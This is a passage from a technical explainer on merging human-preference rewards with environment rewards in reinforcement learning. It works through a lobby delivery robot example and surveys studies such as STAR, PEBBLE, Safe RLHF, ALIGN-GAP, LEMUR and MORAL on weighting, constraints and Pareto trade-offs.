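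The researchers prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows roughly with the square root of T, and that the number of batches grows only logarithmically. Any algorithm with such a guarantee still needs a number of answers proportional to T in the worst case. But on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, versions with and without careful selection used at most 150 comparisons and performed about as well as an agent trained with 4.9 million readings of the true reward. The version with careful selection used the fewest. The task is easy, however, and a program supplied the answers.

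### Getting more out of each answer

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, leave the choice of queries alone and change how the algorithm learns from the answers. With only a hundred comparisons, a neural network can fit every answer and keep lowering its loss by pushing the scores of chosen and rejected clips further apart. STAR limits this by softening the labels. A choice of A counts as 1 − ε for A and ε for B, and the loss is then lowest when the gap between the clips' scores is

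log((1 − ε) / ε)

With ε = 0.05, the best gap is 2.9 points, whereas with ordinary labels it has no limit. Agents also tend to overestimate the value of actions they have rarely tried, so STAR pulls the policy toward actions that look good in the stored experience. On a simulated running task, this overestimate was 7 percent with STAR and 25 to 32 percent with two earlier methods.

Across six simulated tasks with between 100 and 4,000 answers each, STAR averaged 94 percent of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. The best earlier method reached 70 percent and PEBBLE 53 percent. Softening the labels and constraining the policy both helped. On the running task, the full method scored 714, compared with 609 without softened labels, 580 without the constraint and 492 without either.

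A simulated teacher that never made mistakes gave all of these answers. Bai and colleagues also trained agents on recordings of past behavior that real people had compared. They report an average improvement of 29.7 percent in these tests, but the gain over the strongest earlier method in their results was only about 5 percent on maze tasks and 3 percent on locomotion. On robot-arm tasks, an earlier method did slightly better than STAR. The large advantage in the first set of tests may therefore not carry over to human answers.

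### Teachers that make mistakes

Simulated teachers answer instantly, but testing an algorithm with one that is always right reveals little about how it will perform with human teachers. Lee and colleagues therefore built five teachers, each with a single flaw, and tested PEBBLE and the older method with all of them.

| Simulated teacher | How it answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total reward | Both methods learned fairly well |
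| Declares ties | Calls a tie if the totals are close | Fairly good; better than the perfect teacher on the four-legged robot |
| Skips | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | Fairly good; better than the perfect teacher on the four-legged robot |
| Makes mistakes | Reverses 10 percent of its answers | Often poor |
| Inconsistent | Chooses at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities | Often poor |
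| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | No general finding |

Letting people answer "equal" or "can't tell" probably helped, because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists. This is a reason to offer both options.

Wrong answers were much more harmful. Lee and colleagues tried to protect against them by softening the labels, using the formula that STAR later adopted with ε = 0.05, but found only marginal gains. This is compatible with STAR's results because STAR's teacher made no mistakes. Softening seems to help when a network overfits to a few correct answers, but to do little about incorrect ones.

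The short-sighted teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every step that follows it in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65 percent of the weight. This teacher would overlook the lobby robot brushing a sleeve early in a clip if it drove well afterward. Lee and colleagues tested this teacher but did not class it as reliable or unreliable. In principle, its errors are harder to correct than random mistakes because they are all biased in the same direction, so collecting more answers won't cancel them out.

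All six teachers judge a clip only by its rewards, but Knox and colleagues found that regret explained people's choices better. An algorithm can therefore do well with all six teachers without being tested on one of the better-documented ways people differ from the standard model.

### Changing how people answer

A designer can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of building a better model of people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with displays, training and wording. To check whether the better fit led to better learned rewards, they trained agents on those rewards and graded them by the delivery game's true score.

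When the screen displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often at almost every dataset size. This was only a proof of concept, because computing those numbers requires the true reward. Training people to judge by regret also helped. Training them to judge by summed reward made their choices fit the summed-reward model much better, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to what summed-reward comparisons leave undetermined, so getting people's choices to fit a model more closely is not enough if the model loses information.

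Changes in wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers wanted people to judge each path by its outcome, including luck, so they asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The only statistically significant shift was toward regret, which ignores luck. Each group had ten people, so the size of such effects is uncertain.

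A more fundamental objection is that these methods may change what the answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check their results because they had taught every participant the game's point values. There are no known values against which to check the building managers' answers. Suppose a manager dislikes a close pass mainly because it suggests that the robot will soon hit someone. If training teaches that manager to count only what happens within the clip, the answers will fit the summed-reward model better but no longer reflect that concern.

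Any question influences the answers somewhat, though, even "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them, and they argue that collecting preferences resembles designing a survey. The objection is stronger against teaching people a formula than against clarifying a vague question. A designer can partly test for the problem by asking untrained people to judge the finished robot over whole deliveries.

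### Language models as labelers

AI models can also answer the queries, at a much lower cost than people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked language models to choose between pairs of summaries that people had already compared. Their largest model agreed with the human choice about 78 percent of the time, which is close to the 73 to 77 percent agreement among people that earlier work had found on the same kind of task. Smaller models agreed less often, and they frequently chose the summary in the same position even after the researchers swapped the order.

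For robots, the labeler has to judge images. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave vision-language models a written goal and two images of a scene, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then used PEBBLE to train a reward model on these answers instead of human ones. This method suits tasks such as folding a cloth, where a single image shows most of the progress. In the lobby, a still image would show how close the robot was to a visitor, but not whether it was braking or speeding up.

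In *Preference VLM* (2025), a vision-language model labels all the pairs, and people label only those where the model's answers look unreliable. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this matched or beat earlier methods with up to half as many human answers. The reduction depends on recognizing when the model is wrong. A model that consistently misses something, such as how uneasy a visitor looks, will make the same error in thousands of labels, and those labels may all look reliable.

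## Adding the preference reward to the environment reward

A designer who wants both signals to count can add them at every step:

total reward = environment reward + λ × learned preference reward

The algorithm that trains the policy doesn't need to change, because it still receives one reward per step. The hard part is choosing the preference weight λ.

### What the weight means in the lobby

Suppose the managers rewrite the environment reward so that a delivery earns 50 points and every second costs one, without discounting. The 20-second route between the two people in conversation then has an environment return of 30, and the 26-second route around them has 24. The reward model, trained on the managers' comparisons, gives the fast route a total score of −2 and the slow route +1. The combined returns are:

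fast route: 30 − 2λ

slow route: 24 + λ

The slow route has the higher combined return if λ is greater than 2, which is the difference in environment return (6) divided by the difference in preference score (3).

The weight λ therefore sets how many seconds of delay one point of preference score is worth. The managers know what a second is, but nobody chose the size of a preference point, which varies with the raters' consistency. Less consistent answers might have produced a learned gap of 1 instead of 3, and λ would then have to exceed 6 for the robot to go around the visitors. With λ fixed at 3, the robot would go around them if the gap were 3 but between them if it were 1.

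The undetermined constant causes a different problem. At λ = 1, the fast route wins by 28 to 25. Adding one point per second to the learned reward gives the fast route 20 more points and the slow route 26 more, so the slow route wins by 51 to 48. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot detect this change. The extra point also cancels the penalty for each second, so a robot that waits by a plant for five minutes before taking the slow route still gets 51, provided that people are indifferent to the waiting. With any larger constant, the robot would increase its total reward by waiting.

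Adding a negative constant to the learned reward can make the preferences useless. Subtracting half a point per second, for example, gives both routes a preference score of −12, so the fast route has the higher combined reward at every value of λ.

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, analyze a similar sum, but a designer specifies the preferred outcomes mathematically instead of learning them from human comparisons. They point out that multiplying the environment reward and the weight by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. A weight of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the two rewards count equally.

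They also prove a limit on how much the task can suffer. Let π₀ be the best policy for the environment reward alone and π_λ the best policy for the sum. Write J_env and J_pref for a policy's expected environment return and expected preference return. Because π_λ maximizes the sum,

J_env(π_λ) + λJ_pref(π_λ) ≥ J_env(π₀) + λJ_pref(π₀)

Rearranging gives

J_env(π₀) − J_env(π_λ) ≤ λ[J_pref(π_λ) − J_pref(π₀)]

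The agent gives up environment return of at most λ times the preference return it gains. At λ = 3, the slow route gives up 6 points of environment return to gain 3 points of preference return, which is within the limit of 3 × 3 = 9. If the preference reward for a single step can vary by at most C, the loss cannot exceed λC/(1 − γ). With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, that is 10 points. These limits are guaranteed only if training finds the best policy for the combined reward, and they don't show whether the preference return was worth gaining.

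Behavior can change abruptly as the preference weight λ changes. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one action earns an environment reward of 1 but has a preference penalty of 1.39, and the other has no reward or penalty. The agent chooses the first action at any weight below 0.72 and the second at any weight above. The lobby robot ignores the visitors at λ = 1.9 and goes around them at λ = 2.1. An error in λ changes behavior only if it moves λ across a threshold, so a small error near a threshold can matter more than a much larger one elsewhere.

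### Normalization

Designers usually try to control the scale and the constant by normalizing the learned reward:

normalized reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Dividing the preference reward by its standard deviation removes the effect of the raters' consistency on its scale, because if every score triples, so does the standard deviation. The weight is then the amount of environment reward that equals one standard deviation of preference reward. Christiano and colleagues did this division separately for each of their reward models before averaging them.

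However, the mean and standard deviation depend on which steps are used to compute them. If most of the stored steps come from an early policy that bumped into chairs, the mean is low and ordinary driving gets a positive score every second, which gives the robot a reason to take longer. If an empty corner scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and λ = 1, the robot gains 1.5 points and loses one for each second it waits there, so it gains half a point per second overall. A few very low scores for collisions can also inflate the standard deviation, which shrinks the difference in score between a wide pass and a close one. The scale and constant set by normalization therefore have little to do with how the managers value their time.

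A constant can also help for reasons unrelated to preferences. Wu and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and penalized its distance from a target. With a weight of 0.01, its average success rate after two million training steps was 98 percent, compared with 90.5 percent without the penalty. In their public code, though, the penalty is about 2.8 even at the goal, so the agent is penalized at every step, wherever it is. Some of the benefit may come from encouraging the agent to finish quickly. The result comes from three training runs, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish the effect of their formula from that of simpler alternatives.

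### A test with 350 human comparisons

In their off-road driving study, Nayak and colleagues normalized both rewards before adding them. The two drives in each comparison had the same start, goal and obstacles. People could select reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The researchers used 90 percent of the comparisons to train the reward model and the rest to check it.

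The reward model is a small neural network with two outputs, a score for each step and a prediction of the reasons for preferring the clip. Its training minimizes a sum of three losses:

loss = L_pref + 0.2 L_reason + 0.001 L_reg

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss for the choices. L_reason is a similar loss for predicting which reasons people selected. Both outputs share a hidden layer, so a network that has to predict "safe clearance" has to represent clearance in some form, which may help it score the steps. L_reg is a regularization term that penalizes large scores and abrupt changes from one step to the next:

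L_reg = average of rₜ² + average of (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)²

The first part also helps determine the constant, because among sets of scores that fit the choices equally well and differ only by a constant, the set that averages zero has the smallest sum of squares.

The researchers then froze the reward model and trained the driving policy. At λ = 0.2, successful drives rose from 67.5 to 77.5 percent, while average path length hardly changed. They also compared reward models trained with different parts of the loss. Three annotators judged the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced them.

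| Loss used for the reward model | Success at λ = 0.1 | Success at λ = 0.2 | Obstacle clearance at λ = 0.2 | Annotators' preference rate at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 2.01 | 67% |
| Choices and regularization | 75.0% | 81.7% | 2.05 | 82% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80% |

When trained on the raters' choices alone, the learned reward did no better than the environment reward's 67.5 percent. Adding the raters' reasons improved the result, but regularization at λ = 0.2 improved it more and required no extra work from the raters. The researchers normalized the scores afterward, so regularization probably helped by making the scores smoother rather than smaller.

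It is hard to tell from these results which weight is best. Doubling λ raised the success rate for one version of the reward model and lowered it for the other three. None of the four success rates at λ = 0.2 matches the 77.5 percent in the main comparison. With only 30 drives per method, a difference of ten percentage points is about three drives, so chance could explain much of this variation. The study is evidence that a few hundred comparisons can improve a policy that already has a reasonable environment reward, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

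### Varying the weight

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, varied the weight much more systematically, using simulated users. Their users want different things but agree about safety. In one task, for example, each user wants a ball to reach a different corner of a map, and all of them want it to avoid hazardous areas. A program fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and combines it with the reward for a new task, such as reaching some other location. The task reward ignores the hazards. The combined reward is

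r = (1 − ω) r_task + ω r_pref

This is the same weighted sum with λ = ω/(1 − ω), apart from an overall scale. An ω of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9.

Lin and Brown scaled task performance so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained with the true safety rule scores 1. Safety cost is 1 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. That agent's task performance averaged 1.46 over six environments, because in several of them breaking the safety rule, for instance by exceeding a speed limit, earns more task reward.

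The learned reward was often much larger in scale than the task reward, so the researchers penalized large scores and normalized the result. Performance still depended heavily on the weight ω. Small values often produced good task performance but many safety violations, while large values often reduced violations at the expense of task performance. With ω = 0.5, task performance averaged 0.82 and safety cost averaged 0.05, but results varied widely between environments. A ball that had to run at a set speed between two walls reached full task performance without any violations. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that had to obey a speed limit, scored only 0.44 on the task and still had a safety cost of 0.11.

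Averaged over ten values of the weight ω from 0.1 to 1, task performance was 1.07 and safety cost was 0.35. A designer who tuned ω for each environment would do better than this average. But tuning requires a way to measure safety. A designer who could compute the safety cost could put it in the reward directly or limit it. Otherwise, the designer has to train policies at several weights and ask people to judge the resulting behavior.

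The best weight can also depend on settings that have nothing to do with preferences. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tests a weighted sum for steering an existing robot policy along requested routes. A weight of 1 worked best when the step size, a setting of the steering method, was 8, but the result with that weight fell to 55.6 percent when the step size was 32. A weight of 0.1 held up at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest.

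*MAPL* (2026) reports less sensitivity to the weights. Its method adds separate preference rewards for a robot's velocity, stability and smoothness. Quite different weights gave similarly good results as long as velocity and stability, the more influential criteria, had larger weights than smoothness. This problem is somewhat easier than the lobby robot's, because all three rewards come from preference rankings. The lobby robot's designer has to compare a preference score with a number of seconds, so knowing which matters more isn't enough to set λ.

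### When preferences contain more than the missing objective

The weight caused only some of the trouble in Lin and Brown's experiments. In another test, the simulated users judged safety alone, and the researchers added the learned reward to the task reward without tuning a weight. Task performance averaged 1.04 and safety cost averaged 0.01, close to the results of the agent that knew the true safety rule. Adding rewards can evidently work well if the preference reward covers only what the task reward leaves out.

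Ordinary comparisons rarely leave out everything the environment reward already measures. If the building managers mark down a clip because the robot is driving slowly, the learned reward already includes some of the penalty for delay. Adding the environment reward then counts that penalty twice, and the robot needs a larger λ before it goes around the visitors. The designer could ask raters to ignore speed, but they may find this hard.

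Preferences from several groups can also introduce goals that conflict with the new task. Suppose everyone dislikes close passes, but the reception staff also like the robot to keep to the left side of the lobby, near their desk. They supply ten times as many comparisons as the mailroom staff, who prefer the right. The learned reward will discourage close passes and favor the left side. If the managers add this learned reward to the reward for deliveries to the mailroom, a weight large enough to prevent close passes may also pull the robot away from its destination.

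Lin and Brown explain this with the Borda count, a voting rule. Given unlimited comparisons from a mixed crowd, a Bradley–Terry model ranks each trajectory by the average share of other trajectories that users would rank below it. Agreement survives this averaging. If the penalty for unsafe behavior is large enough that every user prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, the learned reward ranks them that way too. Where users disagree, however, a large enough group determines the whole ranking. A group's share of the data, p, is sufficient for this if

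p > (n − 1) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of possible trajectories, and m is the smallest number of trajectories that the large group ranks between any pair that users disagree about. With ten trajectories and m = 0, any share above 90 percent is enough. A group that contributes ten times as much as the other exceeds this threshold, because it supplies 91 percent of the total.

The researchers gave one goal ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. Averaged over the ten weights, task performance fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and safety cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. With ω = 0.1, the agents performed well but were unsafe on many tasks. With ω = 0.9, they were safe on all tasks but performed well only on those that matched the majority's goal. Changing the weight couldn't fix this, because the same weight multiplies both the shared concern for safety and the majority's goal.

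Lin and Brown's own method learns a range of behaviors from the comparisons, then trains a second policy to choose among them using only the task reward, so it never adds the two rewards. Two versions averaged between 0.91 and 0.94 on task performance, with safety costs of 0.02 to 0.04, whether or not the data were balanced. In these tests, simulated users who all agreed about safety made the comparisons. The agents became less safe when the researchers reversed some of the answers at random.

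### Shifting the weight during training

The weight can change during training. In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that already earns a high environment reward and gradually train it to behave in a style that people prefer. Their method, ALIGN-GAP, is designed for game-playing agents that win in ways that look unnatural to players. The reward model learns to score short stretches of recorded human play above stretches of the agent's play, so nobody has to compare clips.

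If the designer simply replaces the environment reward with this learned reward, the agent can lose skills it already has. Its estimates of which actions are valuable come from the old reward, and the sudden change makes many of them wrong at once. ALIGN-GAP therefore changes the mixture gradually:

r = (1 − α) r_env + α r_calibrated

In the standard version, α increases linearly from 0 at the start of this training to 1 at the end. The equivalent λ is α/(1 − α), which is 1 at the halfway point, 9 when α reaches 0.9, and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

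The calibrated reward is the difference between two scores from the reward model:

r_calibrated = R(τ) − R(τ′)

Here τ is a stretch of the agent's current behavior, and τ′ has the same states but the actions the original agent would have taken in them. A positive result means the agent acts more like the human players than it did before. The subtraction also cancels any constant in the reward model's scores. Unlike ordinary normalization, it gives zero a clear meaning, but the scale remains arbitrary.

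Liu and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with four preferences each. The "human" players were other trained agents, whose rewards gave different weights to staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. Each supplied only ten episodes. In one test, the HalfCheetah robot had to match a player that put ten times the usual weight on moving forward and had an environment return of 105. An agent that switched abruptly to the learned reward scored about zero, while ALIGN-GAP came within one point of the player. When the preferred style gave no weight to moving forward, the player's return was 2, and the abrupt switch came within three points of it. Abrupt switches seem to do the most damage when the new behavior still depends on the old skills.

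The researchers also ranked nine agents by how closely they matched each player under that player's own reward. ALIGN-GAP came first in 10 of 12 tests. Without the gradual shift, it never ranked higher than third, but without calibration it still came first or second in eight. The exact schedule mattered less. On HalfCheetah, an exponential schedule that reached the halfway mixture after only 14 percent of training gave similar results.

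Liu and colleagues also tested ALIGN-GAP on Atari games, using recordings that an algorithm had sorted by style. In eight of nine cases, ALIGN-GAP's scores were closer to the recorded scores than the other methods' scores were. In one Pac-Man test, though, it scored 134 points more than the recorded average of 148. The researchers note that an agent can also match a player's score without matching their style.

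By the end of training, α is 1 and the environment reward no longer counts. ALIGN-GAP therefore uses the environment reward to build skills and preferences to define the final goal, whereas other methods fade the preference weight to zero. The lobby robot would finish its training on people's judgments alone, and it could become slow if people ignored delay when judging it. A designer who wanted to keep both rewards could stop raising α before it reaches 1. Stopping at α = 0.75 would leave λ at 3, enough for the robot to go around the visitors if the preference scores were still −2 and +1.

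## Setting the trade-off with constraints and multiple objectives

A designer who fixes the preference weight λ before training must decide how much courtesy counts before seeing how the robot behaves with that weight. The designer can instead set a minimum standard for one of the two signals, rank the signals by priority, or have people compare finished behavior and infer the trade-off from their answers. These methods keep the two returns separate for longer than a weighted sum does.

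### Pareto-optimal policies

Each policy has two scores, its expected environment return and its expected preference return. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the score pairs of all such policies make up the Pareto front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states the same definition for any number of objectives.

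In the lobby, the fast route scores (30, −2) and the slow route scores (24, 1), so neither dominates. Waiting ten seconds by a plant before taking the slow route might score (14, 1). The slow route dominates that option, so the managers can reject it without deciding how much courtesy matters. They do have to decide how much it matters to choose between the fast and slow routes.

### What a weighted sum can miss

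Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None dominates another, and with weight λ on the second score, their weighted sums are 10, 4 + 4λ and 10λ. The middle policy beats the first only if λ is above 1.5 and beats the last only if λ is below 0.67, so no weight makes it the best choice, even though it is the only one that scores above zero on both signals. If it scored (6, 6), any weight between 0.67 and 1.5 would make it the best choice.

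Randomizing weakens this objection. A robot that picks the first policy for 60 percent of deliveries and the last for 40 percent has expected scores of (6, 4). It matches the middle policy on preferences and scores two points higher on the task, so the middle policy is no longer Pareto-optimal. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for long-run averages. If people always welcome improving one objective without worsening the others, the best achievable policy with K objectives is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies, so two are enough for two signals. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

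The objection therefore matters only where such mixing is unacceptable. It may well be unacceptable in the lobby, because under the mixture the robot ignores visitors completely in six deliveries out of ten, and its care in the other four does not help someone it brushes against in one of those six. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) gives safety, accountability and interpretability as reasons to prefer deterministic policies.

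### A floor in place of a weight

The constrained form maximizes one signal subject to a floor on the other:

maximize J_env(π) subject to J_pref(π) ≥ d

With a floor of d = 3, the best deterministic choice among the three policies above is (4, 4), which is not optimal under any weight. *Divide and Conquer* builds on this by solving a series of constrained problems to find the Pareto front.

The usual way to train under a constraint is the Lagrangian method, which brings the weighted sum back but adjusts the weight automatically. It works with the quantity

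J_env(π) + λ[J_pref(π) − d]

The policy trains to increase this quantity, while a second rule updates λ, here called the Lagrange multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η[d − J_pref(π)])

The step size η is small and positive. λ rises while the preference return is below the floor, because the bracket is then positive, and falls once the return exceeds the floor.

Suppose the managers set a floor of 0 on the lobby robot's preference return. Let η be 0.3 and λ start at 1. For simplicity, assume the robot switches to the best route for the current λ at every update.

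| Update | λ | Route | Preference return | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Fast | −2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | Fast | −2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | Slow | 1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | Fast | −2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | Slow | 1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 | Slow | 1 | 1.9 |

Updates 4 to 6 then repeat forever. The multiplier stays around 2, the weight at which the two routes tie, so the designer doesn't have to calculate that weight. The robot takes the slow route two times in three, and its preference return averages exactly 0. But a designer who stopped training at update 4 would get a robot that always goes between the visitors. Real policies change more gradually, though the same kind of oscillation can occur. Because the method maximizes a weighted sum at each step, it also can't settle on the (4, 4) policy and would swing between the two extremes.

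A floor on the preference return also requires a meaningful zero. Comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the learned reward, so a floor of 0 could be very strict or have no effect. One solution is to put the floor on the environment return instead and maximize the preference return. For example, the managers could ask for the most considerate driving that still delivers parcels in 25 seconds on average. The scale of the preference scores would then no longer matter, and a constant added to them could slow the robot only until its deliveries averaged 25 seconds.

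### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a language model to be helpful without being harmful, and learned both signals from people. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labeled each response safe or unsafe, and these labels set the zero point of the harmlessness signal. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

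The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The safety labels added a term to its loss for each response:

−log σ(C) if the response is unsafe

−log σ(−C) if the response is safe

Here C is the response's cost and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An unsafe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2. In effect, labeling a response safe or unsafe is like comparing it with an imaginary response that has zero cost, on the border between the two. The managers could also mark each crossing acceptable or unacceptable, in addition to comparing it with another.

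Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost and added an adjustable margin to make the limit stricter. The multiplier rose and fell with a moving average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier to keep the multiplier positive.

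The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. On their evaluation prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Human judges also rated the final model far more helpful, by 364 Elo points. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also added new comparisons, and from the second round on the researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers.

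Two further tests better isolate the effects of collecting separate preferences and of changing the multiplier. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 62 percent of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69 percent for helpfulness and 67 percent for safety when they judged the two separately. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more and 0.5 or less improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the changing multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This is a little surprising, since in theory some fixed weight should do as well as a constraint on averages. The best fixed weight may lie between those tested, or changing the weight during training may help.

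Later work mostly tries to strengthen the constraint or simplify the training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of these methods. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence. Suppose 100 test deliveries have an average preference return of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 2. The average clears a floor of 0, but the 95 percent lower confidence bound is about −0.23, so a high-confidence test would reject the policy. RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs, since an acceptable average can hide a few very bad outcomes. LARA, the method proposed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the trade-off during generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

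### Strict priority

A designer can also rank the signals, so that the second matters only when policies tie on the first. This is called lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. It needs no weight or floor, and it suits cases where people reject any trade between the two signals, such as accepting more injuries for faster deliveries.

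The drawback of ranking one signal strictly above the other is that the smallest gain on the first outweighs any loss on the second. If preferences come first, the robot will take five extra minutes to raise its preference score from 1.00 to 1.01. Scores from a neural network almost never tie, so delivery time would rarely affect its choice. If delivery time comes first, the robot would squeeze past a visitor to save a tenth of a second.

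The usual remedy is to treat all policies that score above some threshold on the first signal as tied, which turns that signal into a constraint. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that constraints already contain a strict priority, since any policy that meets them ranks above any policy that doesn't, however well the latter does otherwise. But the priority stops at the threshold, so the robot has no reason to spend five minutes gaining a hundredth of a point it doesn't need.

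### Letting people choose among finished policies

Someone still has to choose the floors and rankings. Roijers and colleagues point out that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. They therefore recommend computing a set of good policies first and choosing among them afterward. For example, a committee that cannot agree on how much a second is worth can still watch five robots and pick one.

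*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model on each teacher's comparisons, then trains a population of policies, each with its own weights on the teachers. During training, it adjusts those weights to spread the policies along the Pareto front. The policies share their stored experience, which makes training several of them less wasteful. On simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closer to the performance of an agent trained on the true rewards, on both objectives, than did methods that merged the teachers' answers into one reward. However, the teachers were assigned preference profiles, so the tests don't show whether people would find the right policy in the final set.

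Another option is a single policy that takes the weights as an input. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) sets these weights for a pretrained navigation policy based on users' stated preferences and the robot's surroundings, so the robot can change its behavior immediately without further training. The researchers tested this in a user study and on real robots indoors.

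Choosing from a set of policies becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. With two signals, perhaps five policies are enough to cover the range of trade-offs. Four signals have three independent ratios, so trying five settings of each would give the managers 125 robot policies to compare.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

Human comparisons can narrow the choice of trade-off between objectives. If the components of the reward are already known or learned, the comparisons only have to determine a few weights, which takes far less data than learning a whole reward function.

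In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first train the best policy for a baseline reward written by a designer, then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories. They use the answers to train a reward estimator, and use the estimator to find Pareto-optimal policies that include the behavior people prefer. Starting from the baseline saves human effort, because people don't have to teach the robot to reach its goal and can concentrate on how it gets there. The researchers collected preferences in a user study and used them to train a policy for a robot moving among pedestrians. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes the result as a smooth interpolation between the learned preferences and the baseline objectives.

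Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, argues for this more generally, on the grounds that a single reward can't capture most human goals and that most robot tasks already have a predefined measure of success. A possible weakness is that people see only behavior close to what the baseline reward encourages. For example, if every policy trained that way cuts through the middle of the lobby, people can't approve of a route along the wall because they never see one.

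Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep a probability distribution over the weights. Their reward is a vector whose components are an environment reward and one or more rewards inferred from demonstrations. Each component has a weight, and at first all non-negative weight vectors of length at most one are equally likely. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The policy trains on the weighted sum, using the average weights under the current distribution.
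2. A person compares two recent trajectories, which the program chooses so that either answer would rule out many of the possible weights.
3. Bayes' rule updates the distribution, with the Bradley–Terry model giving the probability of the answer under each set of weights.

In one test, an agent had 75 steps in a burning room with a fire extinguisher and six lost people. The environment reward gave 0.1 points for each step at the extinguisher and nothing for rescuing anyone. A program answered the preference queries by strict priority, preferring the episode with more people rescued and using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce this ordering. The agent can earn at most 7.5 points at the extinguisher, so a reward of more than 7.5 points per person rescued always puts rescue first. This works because the number of people rescued is a whole number. With continuous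 scores, a gain on the second objective could outweigh a small enough loss on the first, whatever the weights.

After 25 answers, the MORAL agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained by the method of Christiano and colleagues, with 1,000 answers, rescued 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps there. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it also used the environment reward and 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. Still, the result shows that few answers are needed when the components already exist.

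The components also limit what people can ask for. In a second test, agents delivered packages in a room full of vases, and the demonstrators all avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues trained an agent on the demonstrators' rewards alone and gave it 25 answers that favored breaking more vases. It broke fewer as training went on, because no combination of non-negative weights rewarded breakage. This protects against malicious answers, but it also means the weights can't express a sincere preference about something no component measures, such as a visitor's unease.

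Programs gave the answers in all of these tests. When 10 percent of the answers were random, the agents' behavior matched the requested trade-off much less closely. But carefully chosen queries with 30 percent random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen queries with perfect answers.

### Answers as inequalities

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of a few measurable outcomes. The designer chooses these outcomes and leaves out any that repeat others, so that delay, for example, isn't counted twice. The method doesn't use probabilities. It treats each answer to a preference question as a linear inequality that rules out some of the possible weights.

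Take two outcomes for the lobby robot, seconds and close passes, with weights w₁ and w₂:

reward = −w₁ × seconds − w₂ × close passes

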